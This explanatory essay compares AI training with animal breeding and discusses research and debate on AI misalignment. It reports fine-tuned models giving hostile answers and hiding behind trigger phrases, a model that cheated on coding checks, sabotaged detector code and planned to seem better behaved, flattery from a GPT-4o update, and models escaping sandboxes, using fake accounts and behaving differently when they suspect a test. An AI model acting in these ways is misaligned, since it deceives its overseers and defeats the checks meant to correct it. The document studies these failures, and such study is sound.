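In a hypothetical model with two weights, suppose g_X is (3, 4), g_Y is (-4, 2) and η is 0.01. A training step on behaviour X raises X by 0.01 × (3² + 4²) = 0.25. It also changes behaviour Y by 0.01 × (3 × -4 + 4 × 2) = -0.04, although the step was computed from g_X alone. The cosine between g_X and g_Y is about -0.18.

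The cosine only partly resembles a genetic correlation, because it applies to one state of the weights and one set of prompts. Every training step changes the weights, which can change the cosine. The same reply can also give a different g_X if it follows a different request, so the correlation between two behaviours depends on how the developers word the training examples. Genetic correlations change too, as Falconer's mice showed, but usually slowly enough for breeders to predict side effects. AI researchers mostly discover them by training a model and then testing it.

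### Insecure code and hostile answers

Betley, Tan and colleagues reported the best-known side effect of fine-tuning in *Emergent Misalignment*, first posted in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the reply contained an undisclosed security flaw. Then they asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what a bored person might try.

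On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers (ones at odds with what its developers intended) about 20% of the time. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is a better guide to how far the change had spread. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

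Training on secure code did not have this effect. In a more surprising control, the researchers kept the insecure replies but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code to teach a class on computer security. The model trained on this data did not become hostile either.

The teaching control rules out the simplest explanation, that learning from insecure code is harmful in itself. It is helpful to write flawed code for someone who asked for it, but a kind of betrayal to slip it to someone who didn't. Fine-tuning apparently strengthened something in the model that produces both that betrayal and hostile remarks on other subjects.

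Betley and colleagues also trained a model on data in which the flaws appeared only after a trigger phrase. It gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and hardly any otherwise. Someone testing it without the phrase would have missed the problem, much as a breeder looking at hens in single cages would have missed the pecking.

This resembles a correlated response, because training on insecure code produced insecure code and also changed a separate behaviour. But the researchers deliberately chose a bad behaviour, so the experiment is not an example of developers pursuing something useful and getting an unexpected side effect. The teaching control also has no parallel in animals, because a cow's genes for milk yield do not depend on why the farmer wants the milk.

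Researchers have since proposed two main explanations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that changed after fine-tuning on bad examples. One pattern was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Artificially strengthening it made the model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. On this account, the model had learned from its training text to imitate many kinds of speaker, and fine-tuning on insecure code made it more likely to imitate the nastier ones. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the misalignment.

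The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* gives the other explanation, that narrow fine-tuning "erodes safety alignment". On this account, bad tendencies from pretraining return as the later safety training wears off. The two explanations are compatible, since safety training may keep the nastier characters in check. But erosion cannot be the full explanation, because Wang and colleagues also produced the effect in models that had never had safety training.

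Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found something that looks like pleiotropy. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice and identified a single direction in its internal activity that was associated with misaligned answers. Removing this direction also greatly reduced misalignment in models fine-tuned on other kinds of bad advice. If one internal feature contributes to several behaviours, training on any of them can change the others.

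The behaviours can still be separated. The same group trained a model that gave bad medical advice and otherwise behaved well, but only by adding a penalty for changes in its answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, training tended to produce a model that behaved badly in general, which fitted the examples with a smaller change to the weights. A breeder who uses a selection index to hold a second trait steady does something similar, but must first have thought of that trait.

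### Cheating on coding tasks

In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study closer to ordinary AI development. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues used coding tasks from the company's own training. An automatic checker tested each program the model wrote and rewarded the model if the tests passed. But some tasks had loopholes. For example, a program could stop running early with a signal that the checker counted as success.

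The researchers wanted to see what happened once a model learned to cheat, so they chose tasks they knew it could cheat on and first trained it on documents describing how. It soon cheated on nearly every task where it could. At about the same point in training, its behaviour got worse on tests that were unrelated to passing checks.

In one of these tests, the researchers asked the model to help write software for detecting this sort of cheating. It tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts, and the detectors it produced were about 65% as effective as a normal model's. When they asked the model a simple question about its goals, about half of its private reasoning included plans to appear better behaved than it was.

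After the usual safety training, which rewards good answers in chat-like conversations, the model behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved when it worked on longer tasks as an agent.

The cheating came from a mismatch between the criterion and the goal. The checker measured whether tests appeared to pass, but the developers wanted working programs. The sabotage looks more like a correlated response, since the coding tasks never rewarded it.

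Developers can remove both problems by closing the loopholes, if they can find them all. The researchers also tried changing the instructions for each task. In one version, they asked the model to cheat whenever it could and told it that this would help them understand their training tasks. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but the wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. A milder instruction, that the only aim was to get the tests to pass, also worked well.

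This technique is called inoculation prompting. If the instructions permit cheating, a model that cheats is following them, so training no longer strengthens a general tendency to do what its instructions forbid. The teaching control in the insecure-code experiment works on the same principle.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on replies that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. During training, they included an instruction to speak Spanish. When they removed the instruction, the model wrote in English, in capitals. It had learned to capitalize but had mostly not learned to reply in Spanish.

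This may be because training has less to change when the instruction has already made Spanish likely. When gradient descent makes a word more likely, the push on that word's score is proportional to 1 - p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If a Spanish word has a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it, the instruction lowers 1 - p from 0.99 to 0.05, and the push shrinks in proportion.

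Inoculation does not teach a model to write honest programs, and a model that has practised cheating on 99% of its tasks may well keep cheating. The study also provides little evidence of how often the problem arises in practice, because the researchers supplied both the loopholes and the knowledge of how to use them. It does show that rewards of a kind that developers actually use can cause the side effect, whereas few developers would deliberately train a model on unannounced security flaws.

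### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that had a well-documented side effect. Users soon noticed that the model flattered them. It also endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions within days to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

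OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during training, the company scores a model's answers with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. OpenAI gives each signal a weight, so the combined score works like a selection index. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

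An invented example shows how adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 on both. If user ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has a weight of 1 - w, the honest answer's total is 0.8 - 0.4w and the flattering answer's is always 0.7. The honest answer wins as long as w is below 0.25. Above that, training favours flattery, even though the answers' scores on each signal haven't changed.

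This is mainly a case of a criterion that didn't match the goal. OpenAI wanted answers that were good for users, but a thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer at the time. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had likewise blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Flattery was a way to earn approval, whereas errors were an unrelated behaviour that happened to increase with warmth.

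The evidence is weaker than in the experiments because OpenAI did not publish a comparison that left out only the user ratings. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it more recent data. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI thought that changes that had each looked beneficial might have caused the problem in combination.

OpenAI tested the update before release, and most of the results looked good. The small group of users who tried it liked it, unsurprisingly, because the training had rewarded what users like. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update because the measured results were good. It has since said that it will test for sycophancy before each release and let concerns about a model's behaviour block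 a launch.

### Repairing failures that have a test

Once developers can measure a side effect, they can train against it, as dairy breeders bred against infertility. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave this job to AI agents in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The agents proposed training methods and data, tried them on small models, and used the results to improve their next proposals. They worked on ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, that already had public tests.

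The agents found a method that reduced each of the ten failures without making the models less capable. On deception, their method closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, according to Anthropic, compared with 20% for methods that human researchers proposed. A model that started at 60 out of 100 would reach 94 with the agents' method and 68 with the researchers' methods. The agents improved their methods through repeated testing, which probably explains some of their lead.

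Training against a test can produce a model that is good only at that test. To check for this, Chen and colleagues used tests they had withheld from the agents and a program that simulates long conversations with a hostile user. The improvements held up on both, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had worked with.

The agents measured the unwanted behaviour, and training reduced it while roughly preserving the abilities they also measured, so the repair is neither a correlated response nor a failure of the criterion. The result is encouraging for faults that developers know about, but it could not have helped OpenAI in April 2025 unless someone had first decided to measure flattery.

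### Fewer sandbox escapes and more suspicion of tests

Developers test AI agents in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to keep them from affecting anything outside it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one such test, run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

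Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, escaped its sandbox much less often than Mythos 5 (Kovacs, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, 2026). In a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, it used files or passwords from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

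The new model also remarked more often than other recent Claude models that it might be in a test. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI found that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a wider decline in how well people can monitor AI systems.

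A test can also affect a model's behaviour without the model mentioning it. Anthropic therefore examined models' internal activity during behavioural audits and scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. According to results collected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Mythos 5.2 met the threshold for this in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

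Nobody has shown that either change caused the other. Training may have made the model more careful and, separately, better at recognising tests. Or the model may stay inside the sandbox partly because it detects signs that it is being tested, in which case the 3.1% would understate what it does in real use. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI had already disagreed in October, before Mythos 5.2 came out, about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

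The published figures are a slight reason to doubt that suspicion of being tested fully explains the sandbox results. Claude Opus 5.5, released before Mythos 5.2, already left the sandbox in only 3.3% of scenarios. From Opus 5.5 to Mythos 5.2, the share of audits in which awareness of testing shaped a choice rose from 36% to 43%, but the sandbox rate hardly changed. That rate had little room to fall, however, and the audits and the sandbox scenarios were different tests.

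Comparing the cases where the model suspects a test with those where it doesn't would be difficult. If the model suspected a test in 96% of 1,000 sandbox scenarios, only 40 would remain, and at an escape rate of 3.1% researchers should expect about one escape among them. It is more practical to suppress the internal activity that represents being in a test and rerun the scenarios. When Anthropic did this with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. According to cheema, the company has published little or no estimate of how much awareness of testing changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

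Until someone does that experiment, the case does not clearly belong with either correlated responses or faulty criteria. If the experiment shows that suspicion keeps the model in its sandbox, the closest parallel in breeding is a crop that yields well at the research station and poorly on the farm.

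## The argument that training resembles breeding more than natural selection

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, made the breeding argument in 2022 as part of a long reply to Yudkowsky. It takes up only a few sentences and has four steps:

1. Developers can deliberately shape AI training.
2. Animal breeding is therefore a better comparison for training than natural selection is, and it suggests a different and much more tentative conclusion.
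3. If people bred humans for friendliness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), the results would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the present range of human behaviour.
4. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, it would plausibly break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities.

Developers shape training, but whether this makes breeding the better comparison is a matter of judgement, since a comparison can be good for one purpose and poor for another. The two predictions about humans are conjectures, because nobody has bred people for friendliness. Christiano worded both cautiously.

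The closest evidence comes from Belyaev's foxes, most of which sought out human company after 30 to 35 generations, although they still snarled at one another. Dogs also fit the prediction, but natural selection may have tamed their ancestors before anyone bred them on purpose. The other animals give more reason for doubt. Commercial hens that laid well in single cages died in large numbers in shared ones. Flour beetles selected for small populations reached them in several ways, including cannibalism. Broiler breeders kept selecting for growth after they knew about the harm, so people who can run a breeding programme carefully won't necessarily do so. Holstein breeders did correct their mistake, but it took them decades.

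Christiano limited his first prediction to the present range of human behaviour. The limit matters because friendliness may not carry over fully to new conditions, just as a crop's yield at a research station may not carry over to a poor farm. Suppose selection raises friendliness in the breeders' tests by four standard deviations, and friendliness under some new conditions is equally heritable. If the genetic correlation between the two is 0.9, friendliness under the new conditions rises by 3.6 standard deviations, and only about one descendant in 6,000 is less friendly than the average ancestor. If the correlation is 0.25, it rises by one standard deviation, and about one in six is less friendly than the average ancestor.

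These numbers are invented and assume that scores are normally distributed, but they show what the argument depends on. Breeders could test people in most situations that people already face, but they could not measure how friendliness today correlates with friendliness in someone far more capable than any living person. Christiano answers that the breeders would keep selecting as abilities rose, so they would never have to predict very far ahead. In his example, the breeders also come from the population they are breeding. Similarly, trusted AI models could help train their successors, but this works only as long as the models doing the selecting don't have the fault they are looking for.

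### What developers control

The philosopher William MacAskill raised similar objections when he reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. He accepted that evolution gives newcomers a rough idea of how AI training works, and that it shows a trained system may not behave as intended in new conditions. But he thought it a bad guide to how difficult alignment is. Natural selection was not trying to produce creatures that would maximise their descendants in environments they had never met, whereas developers do try to produce AI that behaves well in new situations. He also listed things that developers can do and evolution could not:

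- observe an AI in a very wide range of situations, including ones chosen to make it misbehave;
- shape an individual mind throughout training, in much finer steps than choosing among random genomes allows;
- use interpretability tools, which partly reveal what is happening inside a model;
- train against a general desire to replicate or gain power, which evolution rewarded strongly.

Breeders have only some of these abilities. They can test hens in several kinds of housing and refuse to breed from a dog that bites. A DNA test helps them predict a calf's merit, but it doesn't show how the calf's genes produce that merit. Conventional breeders also can't change an existing animal's genes. MacAskill's list therefore suggests that training offers more control than breeding, which is a stronger claim than Christiano's.

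Recent experiments show limits to these abilities. Observing a model reveals less if it suspects it is being tested, as Claude Mythos 5.2 often did. OpenAI's researchers found an internal pattern associated with misaligned answers, but they already had misaligned models to examine. In Anthropic's study of cheating on coding tasks, the usual safety training improved the model's behaviour in chat-like conversations but not in longer tasks. Developers still have far more control than evolution, which had none. Even so, MacAskill has put the risk from AI takeover at roughly 1% to 10%.

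Other supporters of the breeding comparison emphasise that developers choose both the environment and the reward. Breeders selected dogs to do well in the homes and jobs people gave them, not to leave descendants in every possible environment. A model likewise learns behaviour that suits its training tasks, without necessarily acquiring a general desire for high scores. On this view, it makes more sense to ask how well dogs do what people wanted, and how well models do what developers wanted, than to complain that humans do not try to maximise their descendants or that a chatbot does not try to maximise its reward by any means available.

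This is a fair correction to the argument from contraception, but developers can control a training environment without knowing what it rewards. Anthropic's coding tasks, for example, turned out to reward cheating.

Breeders and AI developers control the reward in a way that parents do not. A child's brain has built-in rewards, some of which encourage cruelty, cheating or dominance. Parents cannot remove these rewards, so they have to work against them. Developers can choose to reward only honest or considerate behaviour, as far as they can recognise it. Breeders have a similar freedom, which they have used to produce toy dogs that would not last long in the wild and Pugs that struggle to breathe.

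Supporters also cite dogs as an encouraging result, because most breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked and the exceptions are mainly breeds that people selected for aggression. But the evidence that aggression depends on breed is mixed. Even a reliably friendly dog may not want what is best for people in general. One supporter concedes that a superintelligent creature with a dog's psychology might replace humans with owners it liked better.

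The table compares the three processes on the points that matter most to the argument.

| | Natural selection | Breeding | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criterion | Nobody | Breeders, influenced by buyers and rivals | Developers, influenced by users and rivals |
| Foresight | None | Some, from records and genetic correlations | Some, mostly from testing earlier models |
| Control of environment | None | Housing, feed and mates, but not all later conditions | Training text, tasks and scores, but not all later uses |
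| Ability to stop and revise | None | Between generations, often over years | During or between training runs, while developers control the model |

Training is closer to breeding than to natural selection on every row of the table. But the table describes what people can do about a bad result and doesn't show how often they will get one.

### Whether a training run is predictable

A defender of the book replied that MacAskill had misread the purpose of the evolution argument. According to the defender, the comparison with evolution supports only a modest claim about a single run of gradient descent on a set of training data, with nobody inspecting the model and making changes along the way. The claim is that the relationship between the training and the resulting preferences is complicated and poorly understood. From this alone, the defender said, the book concludes only that alignment is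 not a job for fools.

The book's much stronger conclusion needs the further premises that some of the complications are hard to detect and some are hard to repair. The worst ones might appear only after an AI has learned and deliberated for a long time, corrected its own thinking, or built new AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves write that if every complication showed up early and had an easy solution, their warning would apply only to fools. MacAskill's points about observation and interpretability would be objections to the premise about detection, and his points about shaping and retraining would be objections to the premise about repair, but none of them would show that a single run is predictable.

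Critics of this defence doubted that many readers would understand the book that way. Developers do inspect their models and adjust the training, so anyone making an argument about a training run where nobody does this needs to explain how it applies to real practice. The critics also thought it unfair to require MacAskill to observe a distinction that the book does not make clear.

The defence is still useful, whether or not it describes the book accurately, because it separates two questions that the breeding comparison can help answer. The first is whether the result of a single run can be predicted. Wade's beetle populations were selected on the same criterion but became small in different ways. The second is whether faults can be detected and repaired. Holstein breeders failed to prevent the loss of fertility but eventually stopped it. Together, these results suggest that an unpredictable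 process can still be manageable if people notice the faults in time and are able to wait for a correction.

A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, giving a personal view, answered the breeding comparison more directly. Tigers are bright orange because their prey have trouble telling orange from green. The need to hide from deer did not stop tigers from becoming conspicuous to animals with better colour vision. Similarly, training might constrain only the traits that developers test, leaving others free to change in ways that matter later.

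The same reply mentions Bulldogs and Pugs, which people could not breed for the look they wanted without also causing breathing problems. These are weak examples of an unnoticed change, because owners could hear the problem. Holsteins fit the argument better, because farmers could see little sign in their own records that selecting for milk would reduce fertility.

Another critic objected that training does not select at random among all the behaviours that would pass a test, because gradient descent tends to find simple solutions. Infinitely many curves pass through five points on a straight line, for example, but a method that favours simple curves will produce the line. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that training might be so chaotic that repeating it would produce different preferences. If simplicity largely determines the result, training may be more consistent than they suggest. The main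 danger would then be that developers choose the wrong data, because they do not know which data imply the behaviour they want.

A preference for simplicity makes the outcome easier to predict, but not necessarily better. For the model that Soligo and colleagues trained on bad medical advice, misbehaving in general was simpler than giving bad advice only about medicine, though most people would probably have guessed the opposite.

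### Selection across the AI industry

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety applies natural selection to the AI industry as a whole, instead of using it as a comparison for training. He argues that selection will operate on any population that meets three conditions, and that AI systems meet them all:

- AI systems vary, because many organisations build them for different purposes;
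- new systems resemble earlier ones, because developers copy models, fine-tune them or reuse their designs and data;
- some systems spread more than others, because people prefer them.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will be selfish. By this he means that they will spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. He doubts that the reasons animals sometimes help one another would protect people from AIs. An advanced AI may gain nothing from returning a human's favours, and it is not closely related to us. Selection among groups could favour AIs that cooperate with each other and exclude humans.

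In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems could meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. But they regard these as minimum conditions, which cover everything from wild animals to products in a shop. To distinguish such cases, they use Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space", which places each evolving population along several dimensions. These include how accurately its members are copied, how smoothly success changes with small variations, and how far success depends on a member's own characteristics instead of luck. A population can be a typical case of natural selection, a marginal one or something in between. Most computer viruses, for instance, are marginal because they copy themselves but do not mutate.

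Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is far from a typical case of natural selection. Developers borrow ideas from competitors, so lines of descent become tangled, and they can redesign a system completely instead of improving it in small steps. Most importantly, people choose which systems to develop and have some idea of what their changes will do. The more an evolving population depends on such choices, the less it resembles animals in the wild.

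They accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. Lewontin's conditions are broad enough to include breeding, but Hendrycks's evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from selection that nobody directs. Dogs satisfy all three conditions, and people have bred many of them to be obedient and gentle.

Boudry and Friederich propose domestication as a better model and define it as control over reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are fully domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and copying itself. They add that a domesticated AI may still be dangerous. An army could select AI weapons for lethality while keeping complete control over which ones it built.

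They are right that meeting Lewontin's conditions does not make selfishness likely if the people doing the selecting penalise it. But they go too far in saying that everything in domesticated evolution depends on what the breeders want. Aggression can increase as a correlated response even when people control every mating, as it may have done in commercial hens.

Boudry and Friederich discuss breeding accidents, such as crop varieties that became poisonous when a dormant gene reactivated. They see no reason why ignorance of a system's inner workings should favour selfishness. That seems right for accidents in general, but sometimes the unwanted trait helps produce the selected one. In mixed groups of hens, aggression might win a bird more food, and in an AI agent, ignoring other people's interests might help it finish a task.

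A popular version of the domestication argument, published by Human Progress, concedes another limit of breeding. After thousands of years of it, dogs still bite occasionally, and cattle and pigs still struggle when people try to slaughter them. The article nevertheless recommends AI without even a hint of an instinct for self-preservation. Breeding offers no example of such complete success, though breeders had to start with wild animals that had already evolved this instinct through natural selection.

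### Deception and going feral

An AI that understood what people were selecting for could pretend to have the right motives. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would need to have selfish motives already in order to pretend, so deception cannot explain how selection made it selfish. For natural selection to be responsible, the selfishness would have to build up over many generations of AI while developers failed to notice it or select against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no convincing reason to expect that.

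This counts against Hendrycks's argument but does not rule out deception from other causes. In Anthropic's coding experiment, after learning to cheat, a model began planning to appear better behaved than it was, without a long line of increasingly selfish ancestors. Boudry and Friederich exclude such cases because natural selection is not involved. They also leave aside the argument that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to keep itself running and acquire resources. Their paper therefore removes one reason to expect selfish AI but does not try to show that AI will be safe.

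Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems "went feral", as domestic animals do when they escape and breed on their own. If AIs copied themselves without human supervision, and the copies varied and competed for computing power and money, those best at acquiring resources and resisting deletion would become more common, whatever their developers had wanted. Boudry and Friederich consider this a grave danger and conclude that people must always control AI reproduction.

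A model that merely takes a file from outside its sandbox has not gone feral in this sense, because it has not reproduced. Another weakness of the criterion is that it offers little reassurance about AIs that design their own successors. Boudry and Friederich suggest that even these AIs would not be subject to blind selection, since they would choose deliberately and with foresight. But the AI would then be the breeder and could select for its own purposes.

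### Competition between developers

Domestication depends on breeders being free to choose, and Hendrycks doubts that AI developers will be. A company that supervises its AI closely may work more slowly and pay more than a rival that does not, so each company may give its AI more control than it would like. He sees this as part of a long trend in which developers replaced hand-designed systems with ones that learn from labelled examples, and then with ones that learn without labels and adapt more freely.

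He also points out that a group can produce a result that none of its members wants. Suppose people move only if a third or fewer of their neighbours belong to their own group. Even this mild preference can lead to a highly segregated city. Similarly, developers might create a reckless industry even if every one of them would prefer a cautious one.

Suppose this kind of selection favors a less cautious type of AI, which starts with 1% of all use and whose use grows 5% faster than the cautious type's with each round of releases. It would reach half of all use after about 94 rounds, or after about 25 if the advantage were 20%. If regulation or wary customers turned the advantage into a disadvantage, the less cautious type's share would decline from the start. Hendrycks and his critics could both accept this arithmetic, since they disagree mainly about which type will have the advantage.

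Boudry and Friederich expect that the right incentives can favour safety. Flying became much safer although airlines competed, because governments regulate airlines, passengers avoid dangerous ones, and accidents are expensive. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer as companies competed. According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks accepts that competition can improve safety. They accept that AI will be harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors, because it has many more uses and ways to fail, and engineers understand it less well.

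Airline passengers have an unusually strong interest in safety because their own lives are at risk. Dairy breeders had a similar incentive to restore fertility, because infertile cows cost farmers money. Broiler breeders had less incentive to prevent lameness, which mainly harms the chickens. By this reasoning, competition should discourage AI faults that annoy or endanger the paying user, such as code that does not work. It should do much less to prevent harm to other people, unless the law makes developers pay for that harm. It may even encourage faults that users enjoy, such as flattery.

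The closest example to what Hendrycks fears is Muir's story about Newsham Hybrids, whose new owners discarded its peaceful pigs because ordinary pigs beat them up. People controlled the breeding, but competition between the pigs led the owners to prefer the more aggressive ones. The story rests only on Muir's recollection, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

Hendrycks is less opposed to domestication than this dispute suggests. When he compares the evolutionary view of AI risk with the more usual focus on training objectives, he lists domestication as the alternative to a single airtight solution to alignment. He also proposes a "Leviathan", a collective of agents that would stop others from behaving selfishly. Boudry and Friederich think AI is already domesticated and must remain so. Hendrycks expects competition to undo domestication unless institutions prevent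 it.

### Choosing between analogies

Some critics think the whole debate relies too much on comparisons. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer vague theoretical arguments, illustrated with long parables and analogies, instead of the evidence readers would expect.

Matthew Barnett had earlier objected to how people choose their analogies. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had discussed a comparison between training an AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asked why she had not chosen a golden retriever. He thought the chimpanzee analogy showed that a carefully raised AI might turn out to be dangerous, but gave no reason to think this is likely.

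One reader replied that the golden retriever was the more selective choice, because people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species, and each one took a long time and remains incompletely domesticated. Barnett answered that researchers do not selectively breed chimpanzees, whereas training does select AI systems for good behaviour. He wanted people to argue from how AI systems actually work, rather than switch to the retriever analogy.

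The two sides were using different comparison groups. All animal species may be relevant to whether an arbitrary powerful mind would be safe to live with, and few of them make good pets. To judge whether selecting for friendliness produces it, the relevant cases are populations that people have selected for friendliness, such as Belyaev's foxes. These cases are more encouraging, but they may be a biased sample too, because people probably domesticated the species that were easiest to tame.

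Barnett accepts analogies as evidence if people look for all the relevant cases, not just the ones that support their view. Breeding stories may not meet this standard. Writers retell the surprising ones and sometimes embellish them, as they did with Muir's hens, while programmes that produced the intended result and little else attract less attention. A few famous cases therefore cannot show how often breeding goes wrong.

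Defenders of analogies reply that nobody has a detailed theory of future AI to use instead. Barnett expects AI to fit into society much as present chatbots do, but in doing so he assumes that future systems will resemble current ones. An explicit analogy at least makes such an assumption easier to see and dispute.

Whether contraception counts as a distribution shift depends on which part of a human corresponds to a model's weights, and biology alone cannot settle that. Barnett endorses an objection by the researcher Quintin Pope, who argues that modern humans were not trained in the ancestral environment and then moved to a new one. Each person's brain learns throughout life, and a person who uses contraception grew up in a world that had it. On this view, ancestral and modern humans are like two models trained on different data, and comparing them tells us little about how one trained model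 behaves when conditions change. The opposing view is that genes are the most fixed thing about us and come almost entirely from older environments, so a lifetime of learning resembles the lighter adjustments developers make after the main training.

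## Where training differs from breeding

Breeders influence their animals mainly by choosing which ones have offspring. The differences between those offspring come from reshuffled chromosomes and occasional mutations, and breeders have to select from the variants that appear. Gradient descent adjusts every weight in the direction that improves the result on the current batch of examples, so it doesn't depend on a useful variant appearing by chance.

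A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one animal out of 20 conveys log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. If a model gives the actual next word a probability of 1 in 1,000, that word conveys about 10 bits, and pretraining covers trillions of words.

The blogger Zack Davis makes a similar point in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI. The optimist can't imagine anyone breeding an animal that speaks perfect English. Breeders work with traits the wild animal already has, because building new ones from scratch takes too long, whereas developers train language models from a blank slate.

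### Precision on the examples and behaviour elsewhere

This precision applies only to what the examples cover. Suppose a tiny model scores answers by the formula

score = w₁ × truth + w₂ × appeal

and that in every training example the true answers are also the appealing ones, so truth and appeal are both 1 or both 0. The developers want true answers to score 1. Their data can only fix the sum of w₁ and w₂. If the weights start at (0, 0), gradient descent moves them to (0.5, 0.5). If they start at (−1, 2), the error is already zero and they stay there. Both models are perfect on the training examples, but a false, appealing answer scores 0.5 in the model that started at (0, 0) and 2 in the model that started at (−1, 2).

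Adding an example of a false but appealing answer would help more than fitting the same examples more exactly, which would not help at all. Developers can add as many such examples as they can think of, and this is a large part of the optimist's case in Davis's dialogue. Natural selection gave very sparse feedback, because it depended only on which genes spread, and many different drives could spread them. Developers can specify billions of outputs, which rules out far more alternatives. It doesn't rule out those that nobody thought to cover, and breeders have the same problem with traits they don't record.

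### Training the same model with and without gradients

Researchers can partly test what precision contributes by training the same language model in two ways. Evolution strategies make random changes to a model's weights, score the variants, and use the scores to update the original. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared evolution strategies with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard gradient-based way to reinforce correct answers. They trained two small models with each method on four sets of mathematics and reasoning problems. In seven of the eight comparisons, the two methods' accuracies were within about four percentage points of each other.

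Abdi and colleagues then tested one of the models on common sense, which the training was not meant to change. Its score was stable after GRPO but fell by about 10% with evolution strategies, and it kept falling after the model had stopped improving on the new task. Evolution strategies also moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO did, which left about 95% of them almost unchanged.

A later experiment weakens this evidence that a more precise method has fewer side effects. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that most of the weight changes made by evolution strategies had little effect, and that a model's weights could change a lot without the model losing other abilities. They attributed the earlier loss to overfitting, in which a model adapts to the peculiarities of a small training set. Abdi and colleagues had used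 only 200 examples per task.

GRPO raised first-try accuracy more than evolution strategies did, but as a side effect it often reduced the chance of finding a correct answer in many tries. In the easier of Ba and colleagues' two settings, the trained model did worse than the original at both 16 and 32 tries in 15 of 18 comparisons.

Suppose, for example, that a model solves each of two problems 20% of the time, and after training it solves one of them 90% of the time and the other never. Its average accuracy on the first try rises from 20% to 45%. With 16 tries at each problem, however, the original model has a 1 − 0.8¹⁶ ≈ 97% chance of solving each one, while the trained model can solve only one of them.

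Evolution strategies are also less like breeding than they sound. Modern versions do not keep the best variant. They average all the random changes, giving more weight to those that scored well:

change in weights = α × average of (zᵢ × εᵢ)

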